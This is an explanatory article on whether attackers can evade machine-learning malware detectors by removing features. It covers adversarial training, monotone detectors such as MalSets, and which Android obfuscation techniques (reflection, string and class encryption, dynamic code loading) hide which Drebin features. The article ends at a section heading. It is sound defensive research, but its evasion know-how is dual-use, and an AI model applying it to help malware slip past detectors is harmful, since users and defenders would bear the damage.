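# Can attackers remove malware features through obfuscation and dynamic loading?

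## What does training against added features promise?

Malware is software written to do harm, and a malware detector is a program that classifies other programs as malicious or benign. A static detector examines a program's file without running it, which takes so little computation that it can check very large numbers of files. Many static detectors now use machine learning models, which engineers train on large collections of labelled programs to learn which properties are associated with malware. Malware authors respond by altering their programs until the detector classifies them as benign. Researchers call these altered programs adversarial examples, and since about 2016 they have tried to train detectors that still catch them.

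Much of that work assumes that malware authors can add features to a program but cannot remove any. Two common techniques put this assumption in doubt. Obfuscation disguises code so that its purpose no longer shows in the file, and dynamic loading lets a program decrypt, unpack or fetch part of its code only after it has started. How much these techniques undermine the work depends on what the assumption made possible and why researchers thought it was reasonable.

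### From a file to a row of ones and zeros

A static feature is a property that software can read from a program file without running the program. This software, called the extractor, checks the file for each of a fixed list of m features and records a one if it finds the feature and a zero otherwise. The resulting row of m digits is the program's feature vector, and the detector's verdict depends only on this vector.

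Every Android app carries a manifest, a file that declares the app's components and the permissions it requests. If the extractor's list has only three entries, for permission to send text messages, use the camera and reach the internet, an app that requests the first and third becomes the vector [1, 0, 1]. Real lists are far longer. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) uses DREBIN, a public collection of 129,013 Android apps and 545,333 features. These include 3,812 requested permissions, 315 suspicious function calls in the code and 310,447 network addresses. The average app has only 48 features, so its vector is almost entirely zeros.

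On Windows, the corresponding example is the import table. A Windows program usually writes to the disk by calling a system library function such as WriteFile, and its import table lists the library functions that Windows should link when the program starts. An extractor can turn that table into a vector with one position per function.

In both cases, a value of one means that the program lists a feature, but the program may never use it. An app can request camera access without ever opening the camera, and a program can import a function without ever calling it.

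### Why attackers may add but not remove

That gap makes features easy to add. Grosse and colleagues built an attack that repeatedly finds and adds the absent manifest feature that would push the verdict furthest towards benign, up to a limit of 20 features. The evasion rate, the share of previously detected malware that an attack gets classified as benign, ranged from 35 to 84 percent, depending on the neural network and the mix of its training data.

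They restricted themselves to additions because evading the detector is useless if the malware stops working. An extra line in the manifest does not interfere with anything the app already does. They wrote that changing the code would take more effort and care.

Hu and Tan (2017) gave the best-known example of the argument in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*. A program with WriteFile removed can no longer write files and may fail. Their attack, MalGAN, uses a neural network to propose extra features and adds them to the malware's vector, leaving every original 1 in place. Against a random forest, a detector made of many decision trees, it cut the share of test malware detected from 95.4 to 0.2 percent. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) repeats the argument with DeleteFile in place of WriteFile.

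Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, were more guarded. They pointed out that a malware author who drops an import needs another route to the same functionality, which they judged "likely possible but might not be trivial". They thought a defence that made evasion harder was worth having even if it could fail. They also noted that attackers can easily replace a static import with a dynamic one, where the program looks up the same function while it runs. So they merged the two kinds of import into a single feature, using records from test runs, which a purely static extractor does not have. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, say that removing a static import requires the malware's source code, which a criminal who rents malware as a service may not have.

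The breakage argument is sound for a program that loses the ability to write files, but it does not cover one that keeps the ability and loses only the entry in the import table, which is what the feature vector records. Neither Grosse and colleagues nor Hu and Tan measured how often removals break malware. They ruled removals out to be safe, which is sensible when designing an attack, because the attacker's samples should work, but riskier when designing a defence.

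### The addition-only reachable set

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, carried the restriction over from attack to defence and wrote it down exactly. They start from the set of all feature vectors that preserve the functionality of a malicious program with vector x. This is the program's reachable set: everything an attacker can turn the vector into while the malware keeps working. Then they equate that set with the vectors one gets by turning zeros into ones:

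S(x) = {x̄ ∈ {0,1}^m : x AND x̄ = x}

The AND of the two vectors has a 1 only where both vectors have a 1. For the result to equal x, x̄ must have a 1 wherever x does. At every other position x̄ can be 0 or 1, so the set has 2^(m − number of 1s in x) members.

Their worked example has three features. A program with the vector [1, 0, 0] has two zeros, so it can reach 2² = 4 vectors: [1, 0, 0] itself, [1, 1, 0], [1, 0, 1] and [1, 1, 1]. A program with the vector [0, 1, 1] has one zero, so it can reach only [0, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1]. Neither program can reach [0, 0, 0], because an attacker would have to remove a feature. Their experiment uses 22,761 Windows functions, so a program that imports 100 of them has 2^22,661 reachable vectors, a number with more than 6,800 digits.

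S(x) defines the addition-only threat model in terms of feature vectors, but attackers distribute programs. Researchers therefore separate feature-space attacks, which edit the feature vector directly, from problem-space attacks, which edit the program itself and must leave it running. Gimenez and colleagues explain that the distinction hardly matters for images, because altered image features can be turned back into a picture. Nobody can rebuild a working program from its feature vector alone. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) classes MalGAN as a feature-space attack for this reason, and the methods of Al-Dujaili and colleagues belong in the same category. They treat their altered malware as functional because it satisfies the definition of S(x), without running it.

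S(x) can therefore be both too broad and too narrow as a model of real attackers. It may contain vectors that no working program can produce, which makes the defender's task harder than necessary. It also leaves out every vector that a working program could reach by losing a feature.

### Training on the worst additions

Ordinary training adjusts a model's internal weights, θ, so as to make the average loss small. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label y. Adversarial training replaces each malicious program with an altered version that is hard for the model. Al-Dujaili and colleagues state the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

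θ* ∈ arg min over θ of E[ max over x̄ ∈ S(x) of L(θ, x̄, y) ]

The inner part of the formula represents an imaginary attacker who searches all the vectors reachable from x and picks the one that gives the model the highest loss. E averages that loss over programs, and the defender chooses the weights that make the average as small as possible. In practice, the inner search applies only to malware. Benign programs enter the training unchanged, because their developers don't want them flagged.

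Nobody can look through a set with 2^22,661 members, so the inner maximum needs a shortcut. The paper offers four, each of which uses the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss would change with each feature:

- dFGSM moves all entries in small steps in the direction that raises the loss, lets them take fractional values on the way, and finally rounds them at one fixed threshold.
- rFGSM makes the same moves but draws a random threshold for every feature, so that an entry of 0.7 becomes a one about 70 percent of the time.
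- BGA (bit gradient ascent) stays on whole zeros and ones and at each step switches on all features whose share of the gradient is at least as large as an even split would give them.
- BCA (bit coordinate ascent) switches on a single feature per step, the one with the largest gradient.

All four shortcuts restore any original feature that the search has removed, and they fall back on the unaltered malware if they find no version with a higher loss. For each small batch of programs, the method alters the malware, adjusts the model by one step to reduce its loss on the batch, and then moves to the next batch with the updated model. A theorem by Danskin justifies these steps when the search finds the true maximum loss. The shortcuts find only approximate maxima, and the argument for using them anyway was based on experience with images.

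### The experiment of 2018

Al-Dujaili and colleagues collected 34,995 malicious and 19,696 benign Windows files. They labeled a file malicious if more than half of the antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it, and benign if none did. They used 19,000 of each, with 60 percent for training, 20 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing. The features were the 22,761 Windows functions found in the collection, and the detector was a neural network with three hidden layers of 300 units. They trained it once normally, once with each of their four methods, and once with the older greedy attack of Grosse and colleagues, which adds one feature at a time to raise the model's "benign" output.

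Without any attack, the ordinary model classified 91.9 percent of the test files correctly, compared with 91.3 percent for the model hardened with rFGSM. The hardened model missed less malware (5.7 percent, compared with 8.1 percent) but wrongly flagged more benign files (11.8 percent, compared with 8.2 percent).

The next table gives the percentage of the 3,800 malicious test files that each model passed as benign, by attack.

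| Training | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Older greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Older greedy attack | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

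These figures include malware that a model misses even without an attack, so they are somewhat higher than evasion rates as defined above. The rFGSM model missed 5.7 percent of the malware before the rFGSM attack and 5.9 percent after it, so the attack had almost no effect. The same attack got almost all of the malware past the ordinary model.

The training does help, but it has limits even against attacks that only add features. The older greedy attack only adds features, so every vector it produces lies inside S(x), the set that the training was supposed to cover. It still got 35 percent of the malware past the best hardened model, including about 31 percent of what that model had previously caught. Al-Dujaili and colleagues call the model robust to this attack too, which is generous. The dFGSM and BCA models missed nearly everything the greedy attack produced. A follow-up paper, *On Visual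 Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware* (Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues, 2018), examined the loss on variants of a single malicious file and found that the BCA model resisted only the attack it had trained on.

A count from the original paper makes the result less surprising. Training with rFGSM exposed the model to about four times as many distinct malicious vectors as ordinary training did. With 11,400 malicious training files, that comes to some 45,000 vectors, whereas the sets S(x) have sizes that run to thousands of digits. Any protection against the other vectors in S(x) comes from generalisation, which can fail on vectors that the training attack never generates.

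The 2018 figures are now out of date. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) evaded an Android detector trained with rFGSM in 51.35 percent of cases by changing at most ten features, and in 99.45 percent with no limit. Their search may remove features as well as add them, so these results do not isolate the effect of additions. They still show how much a low measured evasion rate can depend on the attacks tested.

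### A guarantee instead of a measurement

The monotone detector, another design from 2018, covers all of S(x) without searching it. Its malware score f can never fall when a program gains a feature. Formally, if x′ has a one wherever x does, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each feature present and raises an alarm at a score of 2 or more. With weights of 3, 1 and −2, the earlier program [1, 0, 0] scores 3 and is caught. Adding the third feature lowers the score to 1, and the malware passes. If negative weights are forbidden and the third weight becomes 0, the four vectors in S(x) score 3, 4, 3 and 4, so no choice of additions helps the attacker. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) sets out the same reasoning for logistic regression, which also adds up weighted features, and extends it to neural networks. Kouzemtchenko (2018) explains in *Defending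 Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* that the restriction stops a model from learning rules of the form "A and B and not C means malware", which an attacker defeats by adding C.

Kouzemtchenko tried this on the DREBIN apps with the attack of Grosse and colleagues. The ordinary network misclassified 96.7 percent of the altered malware, while the network with non-negative weights misclassified none. Both missed 6.29 percent of malware without an attack, but the non-negative weights raised false alarms from 0.21 to 0.75 percent of benign apps. Unlike the low numbers in the table above, the zero follows from the weights themselves, so a better search for features to add cannot change it.

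The loss in detection can be larger. On a collection of over a million Windows files, Incer and colleagues measured an average detection rate of 61.9 percent for their monotone detector and 74.6 percent for an ordinary one, both at about 1 percent false alarms. Part of this gap of about 13 points comes from the choice of features rather than from monotonicity itself, because they first removed roughly half of the 200,000 features, which an attacker could easily change in either direction. A combined detector that raises an alarm when either model does reached 73 percent. Its monotone part caught 56 percent of the malware, and an attacker could not get those files past it with any change that the researchers counted as easy.

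Microsoft's Defender antivirus has used monotone models alongside ordinary ones since late 2018. Microsoft reported that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of these models blocked malware that nothing else had stopped. Monotone models are useful, for instance, against malware signed with a fraudulently obtained certificate, which an ordinary model may treat as evidence that the file is safe.

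Gimenez and colleagues later specified that the guarantee needs both the detector and the feature extractor to be monotone. With a monotone extractor, nothing the attacker does to the program can lower any entry of its feature vector. A monotone detector then scores the altered program at least as high as the original, so a program above the alarm threshold stays above it. They also proved a converse, that any robust detector amounts to a monotone one after suitable processing of its features.

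Some features violate the requirement on the extractor even when the attacker only adds material. For example, if a feature measures the proportion of a certain byte in the file's text, adding other text lowers it. Lists of imports and permissions do not have this problem, but they meet the requirement only if a feature marked as present stays present. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) still includes this old assumption in the threat model for the newest monotone detector. Microsoft says that to evade its own models, an attacker "would have to remove malicious features".

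## What is left of the promise once a feature can be removed?

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* argues that an addition-only defence forces an attacker to "step up" to removing features, which takes more effort. Its experiments exclude packing, which stores a program in compressed or encrypted form. How much protection remains once attackers remove features depends partly on which ones they can remove in practice, but much of the answer follows from the definitions alone.

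A feature is removed when the extractor no longer reports it but the program still behaves as before. A malicious program's removable features are those an attacker can remove in this way, and the rest are its retained features.

### A larger reachable set

Take a malicious program whose vector x has k ones, and suppose that r of those features are removable. Write x_ret for the vector that has ones only at the retained features. An attacker who hides all r features arrives at x_ret and can then add features as before, so the reachable set is now S(x_ret), and its size is

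|S(x_ret)| = 2^(m − (k − r)) = 2^r · |S(x)|

An attacker who can only hide all r features together can still choose which ones stay hidden by putting the others back as decoys, for instance by importing a function that the program never calls.

In the earlier example with three features, a program with the vector [0, 1, 1] could reach only itself and [1, 1, 1]. If its second feature is removable, it can also reach [0, 0, 1] and [1, 0, 1]. If its third feature is removable as well, it can reach all eight vectors, including [0, 0, 0].

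When r features can be removed, addition-only training searches S(x), which contains 1/2^r of the vectors in the enlarged set. That is one vector in 1,024 for ten removable features and about one in a million for twenty.

This sounds like a near-total loss, but the count doesn't measure lost robustness. An attacker needs only one vector that passes, so what matters is how low the scores in the set go. Suppose a detector for Android apps adds up three weights and raises an alarm at a total of 4 or more:

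- permission to send text messages (SMS): 2
- a call to the function that sends them: 3
- a web address (URL) written into the code: 1

A malicious app with all three features scores 6. The reachable set doubles whether the attacker can hide only the URL or only the call. Hiding the URL lowers the score to 5, and the detector still catches the app, but hiding the call lowers it to 3, and the app passes.

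The same objection applies to the "blind spots covering number", a measure that Al-Dujaili and colleagues proposed for their own training methods. It is the number of altered vectors that training generates from a malicious program, divided by the size of S(x) and averaged over programs. They expected a model with a higher number to be more robust. Allowing r features to be removed divides a program's contribution by 2^r, even if the detector gives those features no weight.

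### The lowest score an attacker can reach

For a monotone detector, the whole enlarged set comes down to a single vector. Every reachable vector x′ still has a one at each retained feature, so x′ ≥ x_ret in every position, and monotonicity gives

f(x′) ≥ f(x_ret)

The attacker can reach x_ret by hiding every removable feature and adding nothing. The detector is therefore certain to catch every version of the program if the retained features alone are enough for detection, meaning that f(x_ret) is at or above the alarm threshold. Otherwise, at least one version gets through. The original guarantee is the special case r = 0, in which x_ret is x.

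Answering the question takes one evaluation of the detector per program, if the removable features are known. If an attacker can hide either of two features but not both, there are two candidates for x_ret, and the answer depends on the lower of their scores. One evaluation is not enough for a network hardened by adversarial training, because adding a benign feature to x_ret may lower the score further.

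In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied this reasoning to malicious PDF files. The objects in a PDF form a tree, which in their data had up to 42 branches below the root, and each of their 3,514 features records whether a certain path through the tree exists. For 3,416 malicious test files, they calculated how often a detector stays correct under every edit of a given type, a stronger test than trying particular attacks. Their monotone detectors withstood unlimited insertion for about 99 percent of the files. To check deletions within one branch, they needed to test only the removal of the entire branch, since any smaller deletion leaves more features and therefore a score at least as high. The detectors withstood this removal for only 5.7 to 8.8 percent of the files, and for none when two branches could be removed.

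There are far more possible insertions than deletions, because the average malicious file had fewer than five branches to delete from. Ranking the two threats by counting vectors would have given the opposite order.

These figures overstate the danger, however, because many of the deletions also remove the exploit, the part of the file that does the harm. Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest edits that would evade the monotone detectors, but when they turned the resulting vectors into real PDFs, none was still malicious. The search had deleted features that don't count as removable in the sense used here. They then moved the exploit to another place in the file where it would still run, and combined this with deletions. This attack produced working malware that evaded a monotone detector on every file they tried, with at most ten changed features and sometimes only one.

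Hardening a detector against additions can make removals more effective. An ordinary neural network in the same study withstood all deletions within one branch for 90 percent of the files, while a network trained to withstand insertions into any one branch did so for 46 percent. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the two training goals. Plausibly, a detector that learns to disregard added material must rely more heavily on what the malware already contains.

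### Hiding a feature can add another

In the SMS example, hiding the call left no trace, but the app still has to send its messages, so something must replace the direct call. On Android, the replacement can be reflection, in which the program looks up a function by name at run time and then calls it. An extractor that checks for reflection will change that feature from zero to one. The reflection feature is a side-effect feature, and the exploit that Chen and colleagues moved also creates side-effect features at its new location.

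Let w be the weight of the reflection feature, and assume that hiding the URL leaves no trace of its own. The app's score then depends on what the attacker hides:

| Hidden | Score | Caught at a threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 | always |
| URL | 2 + 3 = 5 | always |
| SMS-sending call | 2 + 1 + w | if w is at least 1 |
| Call and URL | 2 + w | if w is at least 2 |

A monotone detector can't give reflection a negative weight, so the side effect never helps the attacker. It might help against an ordinary detector. If reflection is more common in the benign apps of the training data, training could set its weight w to −1, and hiding the call alone would lower the score from 6 to 2. A monotone detector trained on the same data would set w to about 0, giving a score of 3, which is higher but still too low to raise an alarm.

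The retained-features bound remains true when hiding has side effects, but it becomes pessimistic. The retained features here are the SMS permission and the URL, if the attacker can't hide it. They score 2 or 3 on their own, but adding w may lift the actual score above the threshold. A larger w therefore helps defenders, but it also causes more false alarms. At w = 2, the detector flags every app that requests the SMS permission and uses reflection, whatever the app does with them.

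### When malware and a benign app share a vector

A legitimate messaging app might request the SMS permission, use reflection for a harmless purpose, and have no other feature on the detector's list. Its vector would be identical to that of the malicious app with both the call and the URL hidden. A detector that classifies apps by their vectors alone must therefore treat the two the same way. It flags both if w is at least 2 and passes both otherwise.

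If a malicious app and an honest app have the same feature vector, no detector that uses only those features can classify both correctly. This applies to monotone detectors, adversarially trained networks and any future model, because the extractor discards the difference between the apps before the model receives its input. Only additional features, or evidence from running the program, could separate the two. Without these, the operator has to either miss the malicious app or flag the honest one, and the sensible choice depends on how many apps of each kind share the vector. If a thousand honest apps share it with one malicious app, catching the malicious app causes a thousand false alarms.

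Monotone detectors face a stricter form of this limit. If a benign app contains all of a malicious program's features, any threshold that catches the malware also flags the benign app, because the app's extra features can't lower its score. In a large collection of Android apps, Herzog and colleagues found such a benign app for 32 percent of the malware when they used a list of 10,000 features. The share fell to 14 percent with 100,000 features and to 3 percent with every feature string the extractor produced.

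These shares come from malware whose features had not been hidden. Hiding features can only raise the shares, because a benign app that contains all of a program's features also contains all of its retained features. The exception is when side-effect features set the malware apart again. Longer feature lists clearly help against unaltered malware, but they help against hidden malware only to the extent that the additional features are retained. Many of the additional features are names and web addresses that the attacker chose.

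### Robustness against any set of changes

So far, hiding has been an edit to a vector. Gimenez and colleagues define robustness in terms of programs, and their definition covers removals without any adjustment. Let M be the set of transformations available to an attacker. Write P ≼ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into program P′ using transformations from M. Let φ be the extractor, so that φ(P) is the feature vector of P, let f be the detector's score, and let τ be the alarm threshold. Under their Definition 1, the detector is robust if for all programs P and P′ with P ≼ P′,

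f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

In words, no sequence of available transformations turns a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. M may contain any transformation, such as adding an import, hiding a call, or packing the whole program.

Their Proposition 1 is the result mentioned earlier, that a monotone detector with a monotone extractor is robust. The extractor φ is monotone if P ≼ P′ always implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′). The proposition follows because if P ≼ P′ and P scores at least τ, then f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ.

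Adding "hide a call" to M breaks the condition on the extractor, because the hidden call's entry drops from one to zero. The proposition then gives no guarantee, even though the detector is unchanged. The detector may still be robust, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and losing a feature such as the URL in the example above may leave the verdict unchanged. A defender can restore the condition by deleting every removable feature from the extractor's list. A monotone detector that uses only the remaining features is robust again, but may detect much less malware.

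In experiments by Gimenez and colleagues, a monotone detector with an unsuitable extractor resisted attacks less well than an ordinary one. They ran eight attacks on 200 correctly detected malicious Windows programs for each combination of model and features. With EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features, an ordinary neural network resisted every attack for 82 percent of the programs, and a monotone network for only 71.5 percent. They then tried 40 hand-picked features that an attacker without the malware's source code should find hard to lower. The monotone network now resisted every attack on every program, but it became much worse at telling malware from benign files. Its area under the ROC curve, where 50 percent is guesswork and 100 percent is perfect, fell from 87.4 to 69.0 percent.

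The relation ≼ can hold in both directions. An attacker who can hide a call can usually also make it visible again, so either version of the program can be turned into the other. Under Definition 1, a robust detector must then give both versions the same verdict, so its verdict cannot depend on a feature that attackers can add and remove at will.

Incer and colleagues applied much the same rule in 2018. They sorted their features by whether an attacker can easily switch them on, off, both or neither. A trusted digital signature, for example, is easy to strip from a file but hard to obtain. They dropped the features that were easy to switch both ways, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept imports, which they classed as easy to switch on but not off. If dynamic loading makes imports easy to switch off too, their rule means they would have to drop imports as well.

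When an attacker replaces one feature with another, a less drastic option is to combine the two. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of an attacker who replaces calls to CreateFile with calls to an equivalent function, CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers one count by one and raises the other by one, so a combined feature that counts calls to either function stays the same, and a monotone detector can use it safely. Their method, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. In the SMS example, the combined feature would be "calls the SMS-sending function or uses reflection". Hiding the call through reflection does not remove this feature, but every benign app that uses reflection also has it.

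### MalSets, the newest monotone detector

MalSets, the Android detector that Herzog and colleagues published in 2026, is a way to test whether newer designs have overcome the problem. It addresses the main weakness of monotone detectors, their poor detection of ordinary malware, in four steps.

First, a general-purpose language model converts every feature string, such as the name of a permission, into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. MalSets can therefore use features that first appear after its training. In the test period, 85 percent of the distinct strings had not occurred in the training year. Next, a small neural network converts each list into 200 values, called channels. MalSets then keeps only the largest value in each channel across all the app's features (max-pooling). Finally, it multiplies the 200 maxima by positive weights and adds the results to get the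 malware score.

Writing h_j(s) for the value of feature s in channel j, and S for the set of all features of an app, the score is

f(S) = b + Σ_j w_j · max over s in S of h_j(s), with all w_j ≥ 0

where b is a constant. A new feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so additions can't reduce the score. An ordinary neural network, by contrast, starts by summing a list of weights for each feature, and the negative weights of benign features can cancel the positive weights of malicious ones.

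Max-pooling was used in malware detection before MalSets. *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) combined it with monotone classifiers to classify programs from a log of their actions. The addition-only assumption holds within a single run because the log only gets longer. A static detector lacks this guarantee because the attacker finishes rewriting the file before the extractor reads it.

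Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google's app store. They trained on apps from 2021, updated each detector every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024. Their five attacks insert up to 100 fragments of benign code into a malicious app. These range from choosing fragments at random to an attack in which the attacker knows the model completely and always adds the fragment that lowers the score most. To save effort, they applied each fragment's known effects to the features instead of building the altered apps.

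None of the five attacks evaded MalSets. They evaded a version of the model without the monotone final step in 32 to 96.5 percent of cases, which shows that max-pooling alone gives little protection against a well-informed attacker. That version can still treat high values in some channels as evidence that an app is benign, and the strongest attack raises those values.

The monotone final step lowered MalSets' F1 score to 38.4, from 48.1 for the unconstrained version. F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, on a scale up to 100. Both scores are low because only about a tenth of the apps were malware and apps changed a great deal over the years. Earlier monotone designs did far worse in the same test. A monotone ensemble of decision trees scored 23.9, and the neural network of Grosse and colleagues, restricted to non-negative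 weights, scored 13.1. MalSets also did slightly better than the ordinary version of that network, which scored 37.5 and which the strongest attack evaded every time.

This is progress, but only under a threat model in which attackers add features and never remove them. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that removal and obfuscation "are feasible" but treat them as out of scope.

### Does MalSets withstand the removal of benign features?

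In discussing the limitations of their work, Herzog and colleagues write that monotonicity makes MalSets robust to the removal of benign features, but that the removal of malware features remains an open problem.

Monotonicity doesn't support the first part of that claim. If adding a feature can never lower the score, then removing one, whether benign or malicious, can never raise it. The score either stays level or falls, and a fall helps the attacker. The claim is true for a benign feature that contributes nothing to the score, as in a linear detector that gives it a weight of zero. But a feature typical of benign apps can still contribute to the score, and monotonicity alone doesn't limit how far the score drops when that feature is removed. The threat is also an odd one to guard against, because removing benign features makes malware look more suspicious in an ordinary detector, so attackers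 have little reason to try it.

Max-pooling does limit which removals can change the score. Herzog and colleagues call the feature that sets a channel's maximum its witness. Removing a feature that isn't a witness in any channel leaves all 200 maxima, and therefore the score, unchanged, whether the feature is malicious or benign.

With 200 channels, an app has at most 200 witnesses. About 99 percent of the apps in the collection have no more than 636 feature strings, and an app with 636 could lose at least 436 of them without any effect. But the median app has only 199 strings, so the limit of 200 doesn't rule out that every feature in a typical app is a witness. The real number of witnesses may be much lower, since one feature can be the witness in many channels.

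If an attacker removes a witness, the channel falls to its next-highest value, which may be above zero. Suppose that in a text-messaging channel the SMS-sending call has the value 3 and the SMS permission has the value 2. Hiding the call lowers the maximum by 1, whereas a detector that adds the two values would lose 3. Hiding only the permission changes nothing. If the attacker can hide both, the channel loses everything the two features provided. The retained-features bound therefore applies to MalSets as it does to any other monotone detector, and max-pooling helps only if a retained feature in the same channel has a value almost as high as the hidden one.

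Evidence on how often such substitutes exist comes from another field, the recognition of three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. The idea of a witness goes back to *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016), which proved that the output of its max-pooled network stays the same as long as a limited set of "critical points" remains in place. The theorem guarantees nothing once a critical point is missing. *Learning to Sample* (2018) reports that removing all critical points from every shape lowered accuracy only from 89.2 to 87.7 percent, evidently because other points served as substitutes.

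That result is encouraging but hard to transfer to malware. The removed points were not chosen to fool the network, and *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) found that deliberate attacks based on the critical points do succeed. A point on a surface also usually has close neighbours with nearly the same values, whereas an Android app may have only one call that sends text messages, and the attacker may be able to hide the nearest substitute in the same way. The five attacks on MalSets only added code, so they did not test how far its score falls when witnesses are removed.

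## Which code features can be hidden in an Android app?

Whether an attacker can hide the call that sends text messages and its nearest substitutes depends on where the extractor finds them. An Android app package is a zip archive that holds the manifest, the compiled code, and resources such as images. Android reads the manifest when it installs the app, so the manifest has to stay readable, but the code only has to be readable when it runs. Attackers can therefore hide almost everything an extractor reads from the code, although the usual obfuscation tools hide far less.

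### Drebin's eight feature sets

The DREBIN collection shares its name with a detector, Drebin, which adds up weights as the detector in the SMS example does. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) lists Drebin's eight feature sets, four from the manifest and four from the code.

| Source | Feature set | What a one records |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hardware components | The app asks for certain hardware, such as a touchscreen |
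| Manifest | Requested permissions | The app asks for a certain permission, such as sending text messages |
| Manifest | Application components | The app has a screen or background service with a certain name |
| Manifest | Filtered intents | The app responds to a certain kind of message from Android or from other apps |
| Code | Restricted calls | The code calls a certain system function that needs a permission |
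| Code | Used permissions | The code calls at least one function that needs a certain permission |
| Code | Suspicious calls | The code calls a certain function that reaches sensitive resources, such as contacts |
| Code | Network addresses | The code contains a certain address |

Demontis and colleagues studied apps that had more than a million features between them. To save computation, they kept the 10,000 features whose frequency differed most between malware and benign apps. Of these, 6,990 come from the code: 3,777 network addresses, 3,029 suspicious calls, 147 restricted calls and 37 used permissions. The techniques below can therefore target about 70 percent of the detector's features, though these don't necessarily carry 70 percent of the weight.

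### What each technique changes

In the earlier example, the malicious SMS app calls the SMS-sending function from one of its classes, the units that make up Android code. The URL of the attacker's server is in another class, the entry point, which Android starts first. The table shows the values that an extractor would record after each technique if it looked only for direct function calls.

| Technique | SMS permission requested | SMS call | SMS permission used | Server address | Function's name as text | Reflection or loading call |
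|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Renaming | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| String encryption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call indirection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reflection and string encryption | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Class encryption | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Full dynamic code loading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Renaming gives the app's own classes, functions and variables meaningless names. It can't change the names of system functions, because Android would no longer find them, so every value in the table stays the same. The only Drebin feature set it changes is the component names in the manifest. If a tool renames a component there and in the code, the old name's entry drops to zero, and the new name is usually absent from the detector's training data.

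String encryption hides text in the code, including network addresses, by storing it in encrypted form and decrypting each piece when the app needs it. The commercial tool that Demontis and colleagues tested adds its own decryption routine. Because this routine is not a system function, it adds nothing to Drebin's lists of calls.

Call indirection routes a call through one or more new functions. The last one still calls the system function directly, so the feature remains. But the indirection changes the call graph (the map of which function calls which), and some detectors use that graph instead of a list of calls.

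Reflection removes the direct call to the SMS function and, as before, leaves calls to the reflection functions as a side-effect feature.

Class encryption hides whole classes, including every call and address in them, until the app decrypts and loads them at runtime. The entry point must stay readable to start the decryption, so the server address in the example stays readable too.

Full dynamic code loading hides the entire original program. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Android packer as encrypting the original code files and adding a small class that runs first, decrypts them and starts them. An app can also download its code after it has started, so that the package never contains it. Either way, the extractor finds only the manifest, the resources and the loader, and all four of Drebin's code feature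 sets contain only what it extracts from the loader.

### When a feature really drops to zero

Reflection alone hides less than the table suggests. The app has to tell Android which function to look up, so the names of the class and the function are in the code as ordinary text, where an extractor can find them. *Light up that Droid!* (Molina-Coronado, Ruggia and colleagues, 2025) explains that RevealDroid, an Android detector from 2018, traces each reflection call back to the name of the function. A monotone detector could use a combined feature, "calls the SMS function or contains its name". Reflection alone cannot remove that feature, and benign apps that use reflection for other purposes do not have it. An attacker who also encrypts the text defeats both approaches, because the name then appears only when the app runs.

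A presence feature also drops to zero only when the attacker hides every occurrence. If an app calls the SMS function in twelve places and the attacker hides eleven, the extractor still records a one. Some of those calls may be in advertising or payment libraries that the attacker did not write, or in an entry point that has to stay readable. Each hidden call would lower the count in a detector that counts calls, but Drebin's feature changes only when the last call is hidden. A tool can therefore redirect a large share of an app's calls and leave the app's feature vector almost unchanged.

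Hiding one call can remove several features. Drebin derives "used permissions" from restricted calls, so hiding the last visible call that needs the SMS permission removes both the restricted call and the used permission. If the function is also on the list of suspicious calls, the same change removes a third feature. The manifest still requests the permission, even though the visible code never uses it. That mismatch is weak evidence of hiding, since benign apps also request permissions they don't use.

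### A commercial obfuscator against Drebin

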